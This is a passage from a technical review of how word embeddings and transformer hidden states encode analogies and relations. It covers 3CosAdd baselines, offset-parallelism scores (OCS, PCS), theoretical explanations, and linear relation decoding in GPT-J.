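Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, say that shared directions exist but play only a small role in 3CosAdd's success. They warn that a mathematical theory of why 3CosAdd works may therefore explain the wrong thing. The warning is sound, but the offset term, though small, has a substantial effect on the test score. In Linzen's results for the Google set, 3CosAdd is more than twice as accurate as the nearest neighbour alone.

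### Accuracy at different distances

Rogers and colleagues grouped the BATS questions by within-pair similarity and measured 3CosAdd accuracy in each group:

| Cosine between b and b* | GloVe, share of questions (%) | GloVe, accuracy (%) | word2vec, share of questions (%) | word2vec, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 1.7 |
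| 0.3 to 0.4 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 16.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 14.0 | 29.7 | 18.0 | 27.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10.1 | 56.2 | 18.4 | 57.8 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 10.3 | 77.3 | 9.7 | 78.1 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3.1 | 85.5 | 1.3 | 83.5 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 | 90.5 |

With GloVe, fewer than a quarter of the questions have a cosine above 0.6, but these account for about 62% of the correct answers. Neighbour ranks show the same pattern. In 36.5% of the questions, b is among the ten or so words closest to b*, and accuracy is 53.3%. In another 41.6%, b is more than about 90 places away, and accuracy is 6.5%. With word2vec, the corresponding accuracies are 58.3% and 2.2%.

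Rogers and colleagues use the distance between word vectors to explain why some types of relation are harder than others. A prefix or suffix that turns a word into another part of speech, as in *happy : happiness*, also changes which words it appears with, so the two vectors lie further apart. Their appendix lists accuracies of 59.5% for inflection, 26.3% for facts about the world and 8.2% for derivation. The main text gives 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%, which appear to be proportions with a percent sign added by mistake.

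The dependence on distance doesn't show that the offset contributes nothing, because the same misalignment causes a larger error over a longer distance. If the example offset has the right length but points 40 degrees away from the offset between b and b*, the predicted point misses b* by about 0.68 times the length of the offset. For normalized vectors, that is a miss of 0.43 when b and b* have a cosine of 0.8, and 0.87 when they have a cosine of 0.2. Accuracy would therefore fall with distance even if the offsets of distant pairs were just as parallel as those of close ones.

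But they are probably less parallel. When Fournier and colleagues compared true pairs with shuffled ones, they found that relations with greater within-pair similarity tend to have more consistent offsets. So the table combines at least two effects and can't separate them the way a no-offset baseline can. Distance also doesn't determine the outcome of individual questions, as the attempts to get from *marry* to *remarry* showed.

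With GloVe, accuracy was higher when b* had many close neighbours, although Rogers and colleagues expected crowding to make b* harder to find. Accuracy was 11.3% when the cosine between b* and its fifth-nearest neighbour was 0.4–0.5, and 44.2% when it was 0.6–0.7. This may be because words in crowded areas often have several close relatives, such as other forms of the same verb, and b is one of them.

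### Wrong answers that keep coming back

If nearness often outweighs the offset, the same wrong word should recur whatever the example pair. With Levy and Goldberg's neural vectors, the most frequent such word was *Fresno*, the wrong answer to 82 questions about cities and states. With the sparse vectors, *daughter* was the wrong answer to 47 family questions. Levy and Goldberg describe these words as defaults, a typical place and a typical female.

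*Fresno* and *daughter* are different kinds of mistake. *Daughter* is a female relative, as the correct answer is, so it is the wrong member of the right class. *Fresno* is a city, but the correct answer is a state, so the example pair did not move the answer out of the class of the question word b.

Other repeated answers look more like single difficult words than defaults. With the neural vectors, *colour* was a wrong answer to 36 of the 1,332 plural-noun questions. Each of the category's 37 nouns appears as b in 36 questions (37 × 36 = 1,332), so the program evidently answered *colour* every time it had to find the plural of *color*, whichever noun served as the example. The British spelling was a closer neighbour of *color* than *colors* was, and no example's offset changed the answer.

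The repeated answers *Argentine*, *Slovak* and *Belarusian* in the nationality category may not be real mistakes. The test's listed answer for Argentina is *Argentinean*, and the other two are probably marked wrong because the test lists different forms of those adjectives too. With the neural vectors, these three words account for 113 wrong answers, roughly two thirds of the errors in that category.

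Repeated answers make up 39% of the neural vectors' errors, but they include cases like *colour* and *Argentine*, so the figure overstates how often the program defaults to a typical member of a class. Still, *colour* is, if anything, a clearer example of nearness outweighing the offset.

### The offset's value in bits

Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, treats an analogy question as a guessing game with two hints. The nearness hint is that the answer lies close to b, and the analogy hint is that it lies in the direction of a* − a. A hint provides one bit if it halves the number of candidates. Finding one word among 400,000 equally likely words takes log₂ 400,000 ≈ 18.6 bits.

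To measure the hints, Montalvão ranked the GloVe vocabulary by similarity to b and by similarity to b + a* − a. When the right answer ranked r-th, he treated the question as a choice among 2r − 1 equally likely words, so fifth place counts as a choice among nine. He averaged the logarithms of these numbers to get the remaining uncertainty in bits. He also converted the averages into a "soft accuracy", which gives partial credit when the right answer is near the top of the list.

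| Questions | Soft accuracy, nearness only (%) | Soft accuracy, with the offset (%) | Value of the offset (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all capitals | 27.5 | 81.0 | 1.6 |
| Google, nationality adjectives | 29.5 | 68.8 | 1.2 |
| Google, superlatives | 1.3 | 46.6 | 5.1 |
| Google, plural nouns | 42.4 | 59.5 | 0.5 |
| BATS, inflection | 7.5 | 27.3 | 1.9 |
| BATS, derivation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
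| BATS, facts about the world | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| BATS, word meaning | 0.7 | 0.3 | −1.0 |

The offset helps most on superlatives and least on plural nouns, which agrees with Linzen's baselines for a different set of vectors. It hurts on word meaning, where adding it doubled the effective number of candidates, so searching near b without the offset would have worked better.

Over the whole Google set, the nearness hint removes an average of 15.3 bits of uncertainty and the analogy hint 1.8. Montalvão concludes that nearness is far more important, and that accuracy exaggerates the contribution of the offset. For example, reducing four candidates to two removes only one bit of uncertainty but doubles the chance of a correct answer.

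The 15.3 bits depend on the assumption that all 400,000 words are equally likely at the start. A guesser who knew the Google set's 506 different answers would begin with 9 bits of uncertainty instead of 18.6. The nearness hint also comes first, so any information that the two hints share is counted as part of its contribution. A hint that the answer is a capital city would alone cut the vocabulary to a couple of hundred words, a reduction of about 11 bits. The offset's 1.8 bits are more informative because they don't depend directly on the size of the vocabulary. The offset reduces the effective number of candidates to between a quarter and a third of what nearness alone leaves.

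### Nearness as part of the analogy

There is a good reply to all of these criticisms. Levy and Goldberg explain that the task in *man : woman :: king : ?* is to change one aspect of *king*, its gender, while keeping another, its royalty. Similarity to *king* preserves the royalty. Fournier and colleagues accept this point. If "capital of" is the main difference between *France* and *Paris*, the two words should otherwise be alike. On this view, a test that removed all effects of nearness would also remove part of what the parallelogram predicts.

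The reply justifies using nearness to find an answer, but it doesn't make nearness evidence for a constant offset. If the normalized vectors of every pair in a relation had the same offset, the similarity between the two words would be the same in every pair, but it could be low, because the offset could be long. Conversely, *sofa* and *couch* can be close even if no single direction leads from words to their synonyms.

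Evidence from people suggests that good analogies usually combine nearness with a matching relation. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave six large language models 846 questions that Peterson and colleagues had given to people. They then ranked about 2.2 million GloVe words by similarity to b and, separately, by similarity to b + a* − a, and looked up where the people's and models' answers appeared in each ranking.

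Ranking by similarity to b placed both the human and the model answers higher on average than the parallelogram did. However, half of the parallelogram's average rank for human answers comes from the 1% it ranked worst. The parallelogram did better near the top of the list, capturing more of the human answers up to about rank 33 and more of the models' answers up to about rank 80.

Liu and colleagues also had people rate how well completed analogies preserved the relation. The models' answers beat the human ones by more when their offsets were more parallel to the example offset. Greater similarity to b didn't help, and in one analysis it slightly reduced the models' advantage. Parallel offsets and ratings are only weakly correlated (0.19 across the rated analogies). Still, the results suggest that the offset is a better guide than nearness to whether a word fits, though nearness better predicts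 which words come to mind.

Linzen advises reporting the nearest-neighbour score next to the 3CosAdd score, and preferably also the score obtained when a is ignored. This keeps nearness in the test, where it has a legitimate role, and shows how many correct answers depend on the example pair.

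## Whether offsets are parallel only for correctly matched pairs

Parallel offsets are evidence about the relation "capital of" only if the offsets of mismatched pairs, such as *France* and *Beijing*, are clearly less parallel. If countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction. Fournier and colleagues call this effect "offset concentration" and use "pairing consistency" for the link between each country and its own capital.

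### Swapping the capitals

In this made-up example, *France* is at (0, 1, 0) and *China* at (0, 0, 1). The first coordinate is 0 for countries and 3 for capitals. The table compares two possible arrangements of the capitals.

| | Paris (3, 1, 0), Beijing (3, 0, 1) | Paris (3, 1, 1), Beijing (3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between France–Paris and China–Beijing | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cosine between France–Beijing and China–Paris | 0.64 | 0.80 |

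On the left, swapping the capitals makes the offsets less parallel, so the vectors contain information about which capital belongs to which country. On the right, the offsets are only 37 degrees apart whether the pairs are correct or swapped. Someone who measured only the correct pairs would mistake a strong direction from countries to cities for a "capital of" direction.

A rough formula shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that the centres of the two classes are a distance D apart, and that each word lies a distance r from the centre of its class, in a direction of its own. Unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the cosine between two offsets is about

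D² / (D² + 2r²)

If D equals r, the cosine is 1/3, although no country has any link to its capital. If each capital deviates from its centre in a similar direction to its own country, with a cosine of s between the two deviations, the formula becomes

D² / (D² + 2r²(1 − s))

When D equals r and s is 0.5, correct pairs have a cosine of 1/2 and swapped pairs still have a cosine of about 1/3. Both formulas are simplifications made for this reference. The shared direction is the same for both kinds of pairs, but correct pairs are more parallel because less is left after subtracting it.

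### Two scores

The offset concentration score (OCS) measures how parallel the offsets of a relation are. For N pairs, Fournier and colleagues shorten each offset to length 1 and take the average cosine between different offsets:

o_i = (a_i* − a_i) / |a_i* − a_i|

OCS = the average of o_i · o_j over all i and j with i ≠ j

The pairing consistency score (PCS) compares the correct pairs with shuffled ones. For a BATS relation with 50 pairs, the calculation has four steps.

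1. Compute the cosine between every two correct offsets, which gives 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 cosines.

2. Keep the first words in place and reassign the second words at random, avoiding true pairs. Compute the 1,225 cosines for these shuffled pairs.

3. Calculate how often a randomly chosen cosine from the correct pairs is higher than a randomly chosen one from the shuffled pairs. (Statisticians call this the area under the ROC curve.)

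4. Repeat this with 50 different shuffles and average the results.

For example, if the correct pairs had cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shuffled pairs had 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the correct pairs would have the higher cosine in seven of the nine comparisons, giving a PCS of 0.78. A PCS of 1 means that every correct cosine is higher than every shuffled one, and 0.5 means that shuffling makes no difference.

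Shuffling within a relation keeps both classes of words the same, so the PCS can't rise just because the two classes occupy different regions. But the PCS doesn't measure how large the cosines are. If all the correct cosines were 0.02 and all the shuffled ones 0.01, the PCS would be 1, the maximum, even though the offsets were nearly at right angles. Fournier and colleagues therefore use the OCS to supplement the PCS.

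### Correct and incorrect pairs in word2vec

Fournier and colleagues computed both scores for word2vec's Google News vectors on BATS. They also built several kinds of wrong pairs. Some combined the first words of one relation with the second words of another, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. In others, random words replaced the first words, the second words or both.

| | Inflection | Derivation | Facts about the world | Word meaning |
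|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS, correct pairs | .851 | .679 | .559 | .539 |
| OCS, correct pairs | .295 | .156 | .198 | .031 |
| OCS, shuffled within the relation | .111 | .088 | .170 | .015 |
| OCS, mismatched relations of the same type | .147 | .120 | .260 | .093 |
| OCS, mismatched relations of different types | .175 | .173 | .223 | .134 |
| OCS, random first words | .090 | .075 | .204 | .069 |
| OCS, random second words | .063 | .060 | .137 | .059 |

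When both words were random, the OCS was zero. The PCS was between .499 and .501 for every kind of wrong pair, as it should be.

The results for facts about the world are the strongest evidence against a constant offset for each relation. Shuffling the pairs lowers the OCS only from .198 to .170, so about 86% of the concentration does not depend on which words belong together. Offsets from random words to the correct class of answers are slightly more parallel (.204) than those of the correct pairs. A PCS of .559 means that the cosine between offsets of correct pairs is higher than the cosine between offsets of shuffled pairs only about 56% of the time. That is an average over ten relations, though, and some may score much higher.

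For inflection, shuffling removes 62% of the concentration, and the cosine is higher for correctly matched pairs than for shuffled ones about 85% of the time. The vectors contain a regular step from *follow* to *followed* that fits this verb better than other verbs. But the average cosine of .295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Fournier and Dunbar summarize the offsets as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more parallel than chance.

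Mismatched relations have a higher OCS than real ones for every type except inflection, and up to four times as high for word meaning. Fournier and colleagues suggest that mismatched classes are further apart, which reduces the angles between offsets. This is consistent with the rough formula, in which the cosine rises with D. A high OCS can therefore indicate that two classes are barely related.

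The formula also suggests why word meaning scores so low. *Sofa* is much closer to *couch* than to *automobile*, but the first words of synonym pairs don't form a different class from the second words. D is therefore close to zero, and so are the cosines, however similar the words in each pair are. A high PCS requires both a shared direction and partners that resemble each other in other ways. This would explain why relations with higher within-pair similarity tend to have a higher PCS. The PCS therefore still depends on how near the partners are, even though it removes the effect of the two regions.

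### Why a mean offset resembles its own pairs

Researchers who want a single direction for a relation often average the offsets of many pairs, as the 3CosAvg rule does. Measuring each offset's similarity to this average gives a biased check of the result, because the average includes that offset.

Fournier and colleagues derive the size of the effect. If all offsets have length 1, their average similarity to the mean direction is

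√(1/N + OCS × (N − 1)/N)

For 50 completely unrelated offsets, the OCS is 0 and the similarity is √(1/50), or about 0.14. Unrelated offsets mostly cancel out when averaged, so the mean vector is short and each offset's one-fiftieth share is a noticeable part of it. The similarity rises to 0.32 with ten offsets and 0.45 with five.

The formula also magnifies real but small similarities. For facts about the world, an OCS of .198 becomes a similarity to the mean of about 0.46, while the shuffled pairs' OCS of .170 becomes about 0.43. Leaving each pair out of the mean before comparing it would remove the bias, so that unrelated offsets would score about zero, but correct and shuffled pairs would still score close together, at about 0.43 and 0.39. The comparison with shuffled pairs is therefore needed to see how little of the similarity depends on the correct pairing, since 0.46 alone would look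 like good evidence of a shared direction.

Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, compared skip-gram with their own faster training method, using vectors trained on the same Wikipedia text. On BATS, the average similarity to the mean offset was .433 for skip-gram and .469 for the new method, which they interpret as better alignment. But the PCS was almost the same, at .675 and .677, so the new method made offsets more parallel without making correct pairs stand out more from shuffled ones.

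### Six sets of vectors compared

Different vectors often score highest on the PCS and on 3CosAdd. The table gives Fournier and colleagues' BATS results, with the PCS first in each cell and the standard 3CosAdd accuracy second.

| Vectors | Inflection | Derivation | Facts about the world | Word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .851 / 68.6% | .679 / 15.8% | .559 / 19.8% | .539 / 6.3% |
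| GloVe | .860 / 64.5% | .710 / 16.7% | .623 / 28.1% | .550 / 8.0% |
| dict2vec | .700 / 50.3% | .630 / 12.7% | .628 / 16.2% | .534 / 3.0% |
| Numberbatch | .924 / 36.0% | .805 / 6.0% | .674 / 5.6% | .552 / 0.4% |
| BERT | .821 / 56.8% | .632 / 28.8% | .569 / 4.1% | .517 / 0.2% |
| GPT-2 | .651 / 11.9% | .732 / 35.9% | .513 / 1.4% | .508 / 0.3% |

Numberbatch has the highest PCS for all four types but never ranks higher than fourth on 3CosAdd, where it comes last for derivation. Fournier and colleagues trust the PCS more here, partly because Numberbatch's developers had found that it performed well on other tests. Its 3CosAdd accuracy may be low because the knowledge database behind it links each word to many closely related ones, any of which can rank above the right answer in a search. The PCS involves no search, so the rest of the vocabulary can't affect it.

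The measures also rank relations differently. With word2vec and GloVe, 3CosAdd is more accurate on facts about the world than on derivation, but the PCS is clearly higher for derivation. Fournier and colleagues think the accuracy on facts probably comes from classes such as countries and capitals occupying separate regions. If so, 3CosAdd understates how regular the offsets are for prefixes and suffixes and overstates it for facts.

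GPT-2's static vectors, which don't depend on context, are the only set with a higher PCS for derivation than for inflection. They also get 24.8% of the derivation questions right in the unrestricted test, while word2vec gets 0.5%. Derivation is therefore a strength of GPT-2 on three measures. BERT has a similar unrestricted score, 22.9%, but its PCS for derivation is the second lowest of the six, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of a regular offset.

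### Ten ways to *remarry*

PCS can be above chance even when offsets are very irregular. When Rogers and colleagues tried to get from *marry* to *remarry* with ten example pairs, only *apply : reapply* succeeded. Their scores for five of the attempts, each a cosine with the landing point, show how much that point varied.

| Example pair | Answer | Score of the answer | Score of *remarry* |
|---|---|---|---|
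| apply : reapply | remarry | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| invest : reinvest | marries | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| engage : reengage | eloped | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| appear : reappear | marries | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| arrange : rearrange | marrying | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The score for *remarry* varies from 0.43 to 0.57 depending on the example pair, so "re-" does not have a constant offset. If it did, every example would lead to the same point and give *remarry* the same score. *Apply : reapply* was the only example that succeeded, but *invest : reinvest* landed closer to *remarry* and failed because *marries* was even closer to the point it predicted. The one success therefore doesn't identify the most regular pair.

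Rogers and colleagues argue that we should expect such irregularity. The prefix "re-" should make words like *again* more frequent near a verb, but there is no reason for the increase to be the same for every verb. People don't treat word parts as uniform either. For example, they judge *settlement* to be more clearly made of a stem and a suffix than *government*.

The ten attempts refute an exact offset for "re-", but they can't show that the offsets have nothing in common. Showing that would require comparing them with the offsets of shuffled pairs such as *acquire : retell*. Fournier and colleagues similarly criticize Rogers and colleagues for relying on a single example when comparing correct and incorrect analogies.

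### Whether training gives any reason for parallel offsets

Schluter argues that there was never a reason to expect parallel offsets. Learning from contexts puts words with similar surroundings close together, so *Frenchman*, *Spaniard* and *Dane* should form one group, and *French*, *Spanish* and *Danish* another. But this principle doesn't require *Dane* to have the same position relative to *Danish* as *Frenchman* has relative to *French*. Swapping the vectors for *Dane* and *Frenchman* would leave the average similarity within their group unchanged but break the analogies.

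This is a good argument against inferring analogies from word similarity, but a weaker one about training, which rewards more than average similarity within a group. *Dane* often occurs near *Copenhagen*, and *Frenchman* near *Paris*. If *Dane* and *Frenchman* exchanged vectors, the program would predict both words' neighbours less well.

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified version of word2vec, the text's co-occurrence statistics determine the best vectors, except that the whole space can be rotated or reflected. Neither operation changes the angles between offsets. Exchanging the vectors for *Dane* and *Frenchman* would therefore make the solution worse unless the two words had the same co-occurrence statistics. The simplified version only approximates word2vec's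 training objective, but its vectors closely match word2vec's in practice.

Training therefore gives *Dane* a specific position, but it remains to be explained why that position should complete a parallelogram. Most explanations start from a result of Levy and Goldberg's. If skip-gram fits the text perfectly, the dot product of a word x and a neighbour c is

x · c = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))] − log k

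The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often x and c occur together than they would by chance. The number k is a setting of the training program. Subtracting the equation for a from the one for a* gives

(a* − a) · c = log [p(c | a*) / p(c | a)]

where p(c | a) is the probability of finding c near a. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, use this to prove that two pairs have the same offset exactly when these ratios are equal for every neighbour c. The proof assumes a perfect fit and neighbour vectors that span the space.

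The ratios also explain why correct pairs could differ from swapped ones. If the neighbour c is *Chinese*, for example, it is rare near both *France* and *Paris* and common near both *China* and *Beijing*, so the ratio can be moderate for both pairs. After a swap, the ratio is very high for *France* and *Beijing* and very low for *China* and *Paris*. Words such as *embassy* or *mayor* may distinguish countries from cities in general, but words such as *Chinese* are common near a particular country and its capital.

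Ri and colleagues checked whether real text has this kind of pattern. For each word pair, they listed the differences between the two words' co-occurrence rates with every neighbour, and compared these lists across pairs. The lists were much more similar for correct BATS analogies than for shuffled ones. Pairing consistency therefore exists in the text before any training. It ranges from a cosine of 0.99 between *prevent : preventing* and *follow : following* to 0.0004 between *guitar : string* and *church : altar*.

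### Equal distances and paraphrases

Ethayarajh and colleagues also express the parallelogram as a condition on word pairs. They add log p(x, y) to the PMI of two words x and y and call the result csPMI. Under several idealized assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors is a linear function of the words' csPMI. So if all the pairs in a relation have the same csPMI, their offsets have equal lengths. The theorem also requires the other two sides of each parallelogram to be equally long and its four corners to lie in one plane.

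These conditions are necessary for a parallelogram but not quite sufficient. The points a = (0, 0), a* = (3, 1), b = (1, 1) and b* = (4, 0) satisfy them, but their offsets, (3, 1) and (3, −1), are 37 degrees apart. Fournier and Dunbar object that four real words are unlikely to lie in one plane, given how far from parallel their offsets are.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the theory by comparing the variance of csPMI in each Google category with 3CosAdd accuracy. The correlation was −0.70. Accuracy was 95.4% for common capitals, where the variance was lowest, and 9.2% for currencies, where it was highest. This fits the theory, but csPMI relates to the lengths of the offsets, not their directions. Rarity may also explain part of the result, because a country and its currency typically occurred together only 19 times in the training text.

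Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from paraphrases instead. In their sense, {man, queen} paraphrases {king, woman} if the words found around *man* and *queen* together have the same distribution as those found around *king* and *woman* together. They prove that

queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error

The dependence error arises because words such as *king* and *woman* don't occur independently of each other. The equation holds for any four words, so it explains analogies only if the errors are small or cancel out. In Allen and Hospedales's *king* and *queen* example, the total error is smaller for *queen* than for other candidates.

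Fournier and Dunbar tested the explanation on many BATS analogies, using 100 million characters of Wikipedia, and found three problems. Only 16% of the required word combinations occurred together within a five-word window, so most of the errors were undefined. Where the errors could be calculated, the dependence errors did not cancel out. For regular plurals, their combined size was 1,006, compared with 177 for the paraphrase error. The paraphrases were also poor. When Fournier and Dunbar ranked all combinations of the 10,000 most frequent words by how well each paraphrased one side of an analogy, the correct combination for regular plurals had a median rank of about 1.6 million.

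Word2vec vectors trained on the same small text, with the same window, performed about as well on BATS as one would expect, so their success did not depend on *king* and *woman* appearing together. Allen and Hospedales could reply that their theory assumes enough text for all the probabilities to be above zero, but that would not explain why the analogies worked without it. The test counts heavily against paraphrases as the explanation of 3CosAdd's success, but it doesn't refute the equation itself.

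### Attributes and cycles

The model by Korchinski and colleagues avoids this problem because the evidence for an attribute comes from the whole vocabulary. It represents each word as a list of independent yes-or-no attributes. Training can recover the difference between masculine and feminine from how *king* and *queen* occur with thousands of other words. With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and a co-occurrence table of 65,536 entries. Only 256 of these entries, or 0.4%, are for two words that differ in gender alone.

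Deleting those entries should therefore have little effect on the analogies. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed this with Wikipedia statistics. When they removed all co-occurrences between the two words of each pair in a relation, such as *king* with *queen*, accuracy on the corresponding analogies hardly fell. Analogies in the model also still held when the researchers kept only a random 15% of the words.

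Of the three theories, this one best fits the evidence that analogies don't depend on particular words occurring together, but it predicts far more regular offsets than researchers find. If attributes acted independently and the fit were perfect, every correct pair in a relation would have the same offset, giving an OCS of 1. The measured values are .295 for word2vec's inflections and .031 for word meaning. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and attributes that form hierarchies.

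Some relations are regular but have no constant offset. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), the vectors for the months form a closed loop, because how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. The loop persists at moderate vector sizes even if all sentences that mention two months are removed from the text. The step from each month to the next is predictable, but its direction keeps changing, and twelve steps lead back to the starting month. The twelve offsets therefore add up to zero, and if they are equally long, their OCS is −1/11, or about −0.09. A low OCS is evidence against a constant offset, but the vectors may still encode the relation in another form.

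## Experiments on relations in transformer activations

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, computes a new vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) at every layer. These vectors, called hidden states, depend on the surrounding text. *Paris* and *France* therefore each have many vectors, and researchers must choose which to use before subtracting one from the other.

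Liu and colleagues compared the models' written answers with GloVe vectors, so they leave open whether the models' own representations form parallelograms.

### Layer, position, prompt and readout

Each layer of a transformer changes a token's hidden state by adding to it:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward part works on each token separately. After the last layer, a decoder head scores every token in the vocabulary by comparing that token's stored vector with the state at the end of the text. The model predicts the token with the highest score.

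The outcome of an experiment can depend on the choice of layer. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) used a simple formula to recover athletes' sports from the hidden states of their names in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The formula worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then abruptly failed. The researchers suspect that the later layers discard information about the athlete in order to predict the next word. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport directly followed the name, the formula kept improving in the later layers.

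Most researchers take the activation at the last token of a name, such as *Needle* in *The Space Needle*, because by then the model has processed the whole name. They also have to choose a prompt. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) put the same phrase before every word in a category. Their arithmetic was much less accurate on currencies without the phrase "You will have to pay in", perhaps because a word like *real* is hard to recognize as money on its own.

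The experimenter can interpret the vector a calculation produces by finding its nearest neighbour among other vectors, or by passing it to the decoder head and taking the next token. The decoder head scores every token in the model's vocabulary, but these experiments usually check only the first token of the answer. In Hernandez and colleagues' data, 69 universities share 37 first tokens, because many of their names begin with *University of*.

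Some researchers avoid most of these choices by extracting one vector per word and running the old tests. Freestone and Karmaker Santu (2024), in *Word Embeddings Revisited*, did this with LLaMA 2 and BATS, excluding the question's own words as possible answers. On inflection, 3CosAdd scored 23.0% and a nearest-neighbour baseline scored 13.0%. In the similar test of LLaMA 3 described earlier, the baseline scored higher. We can learn little from either result about how a model represents a relation while it processes a sentence.

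### Offset, affine map and probe

When researchers say that a model represents relations "linearly", they can mean any of three things. Let s be the vector of a subject such as *France*, and o the vector of the related object, *Paris*.

| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| The relation is a constant offset | o = s + v |
| The relation is an affine map | o = W s + b |
| A linear probe can read out the attribute | answer = the k with the highest w_k · s + c_k |

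In the first formula, the vector v is the same for every pair in the relation. In the second, the matrix W and the vector b are also the same for every pair. In the third, each possible answer k has its own vector w_k and number c_k, which the experimenter usually finds by training on examples.

A constant offset is an affine map whose matrix leaves every vector unchanged. Other matrices can rotate or stretch a vector or discard part of it, so an affine map can represent relations that a constant offset can't. For example, if the vectors for the months are evenly spaced around a circle, in order, a rotation by 30 degrees takes every month to the next one. An affine map can also send both *Stockton* and *Fresno* to the same vector for *California* by discarding whatever distinguishes the two cities.

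A drawback of this flexibility is that the map can give the right answer without using the subject. If W is all zeros, the map returns b for every subject, which is correct whenever b happens to be the answer.

A probe needs even less structure than an affine map, because a probe for continents could label *France* as European without computing anything like the model's vector for *Europe*. If an affine map leads to the right next token, a probe must also exist, since the decoder head's scores for W s + b are linear in s, apart from a normalizing step. A constant offset guarantees an affine map, and an accurate affine map guarantees a probe, but neither implication holds in reverse.

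The five premises behind word analogy tests also apply to these experiments, along with two more. The method should do better than both always giving the same answer and choosing by nearness, and the structure should be a property of the relation it is named after, not only of the correct pairs.

### An affine map taken from the model itself

Hernandez and colleagues tested the second claim on 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays or the past tense of a verb, using about 11,000 facts. They kept only the facts that the model completed correctly, about half of them for GPT-J.

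Their method doesn't train a map on examples. It takes the map from the model's own computation, in five steps.

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", preceded by seven completed examples. Let s be the hidden state at the last token of *Miles Davis* after a chosen layer, and o the final state at the end of the prompt, from which the decoder head predicts *trumpet*. The layers in between compute some complicated function, o = F(s).

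2. Calculate the Jacobian J, a table of derivatives. Each entry measures how fast one number in o changes when one number in s changes slightly.

3. Treat F as if it had this slope everywhere. For another subject x, this gives F(x) ≈ F(s) + J(x − s), which equals J x + (F(s) − J s).

4. Average J over eight examples to get W, and average F(s) − J s to get b.

5. Predict the final state for a new subject as β W x + b.

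The factor β corrects W's slope, which is too shallow. For the four relations checked, the true change was between 2.5 and 4.3 times what W predicted. In GPT-J, β was set to 2.25 for all relations.

W has more than 16 million entries, far too many to estimate reliably from eight pairs of vectors. The derivatives supply much more information than the pairs alone. An ordinary linear regression on eight examples performed worse.

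Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same next token. The comparison is with the model's own answer, but because they kept only facts that the model gets right, a faithful answer is also a true one. The average was 0.59, with large differences between relations:

| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
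| Gender associated with an occupation | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Past tense of a verb | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Language of a country | 14 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Age associated with an occupation | 2 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Country of a landmark | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Mother of a person | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

A high faithfulness score is easier to reach when a relation has few possible answers, so 0.68 is unimpressive for a relation with only two, while 0.88 is a strong result for capitals. GPT-J can name the CEOs of dozens of companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried scored above 0.06 on this relation. They conclude that the model must retrieve such facts in a more complicated way.

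Causality, in the last column, tests whether a change in s calculated from the map also changes the model's answer. To change Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, the researchers took the difference between the final states for *guitar* and *trumpet*, applied W in reverse to get the corresponding change in s, and added this change to the hidden state of *Miles Davis*. The edit succeeded if the model then predicted *guitar*. The average success rate was 0.81, but this was at the layer that gave the best causality for each relation, not at a typical layer. It is still evidence that the model uses the information that W picks out.

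Average faithfulness fell to 0.17 in a baseline with β = 0, where the map returns the same vector for every subject, so most of the score depends on the subject. Another baseline, which passed s directly to the decoder head, also did much worse than the full map, which shows that the answer wasn't simply the token nearest to s.

A third baseline, called Translation, replaces the matrix with a constant offset:

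Translation(s) = s + the average of (o − s) over the examples

Translation was less faithful than the affine map for every type of relation. It adds a vector to a state in a middle layer and compares the result with a state in the last layer, at another position in the text. The first claim was about word2vec, where *France* and *Paris* are two words in the same space, so this result isn't direct evidence against it. Translation's failure shows that adding one vector to the middle-layer state can't replace all the later layers. Within one layer, the difference between a capital and its country, such as *Paris* minus *France*, could still be nearly constant across pairs.

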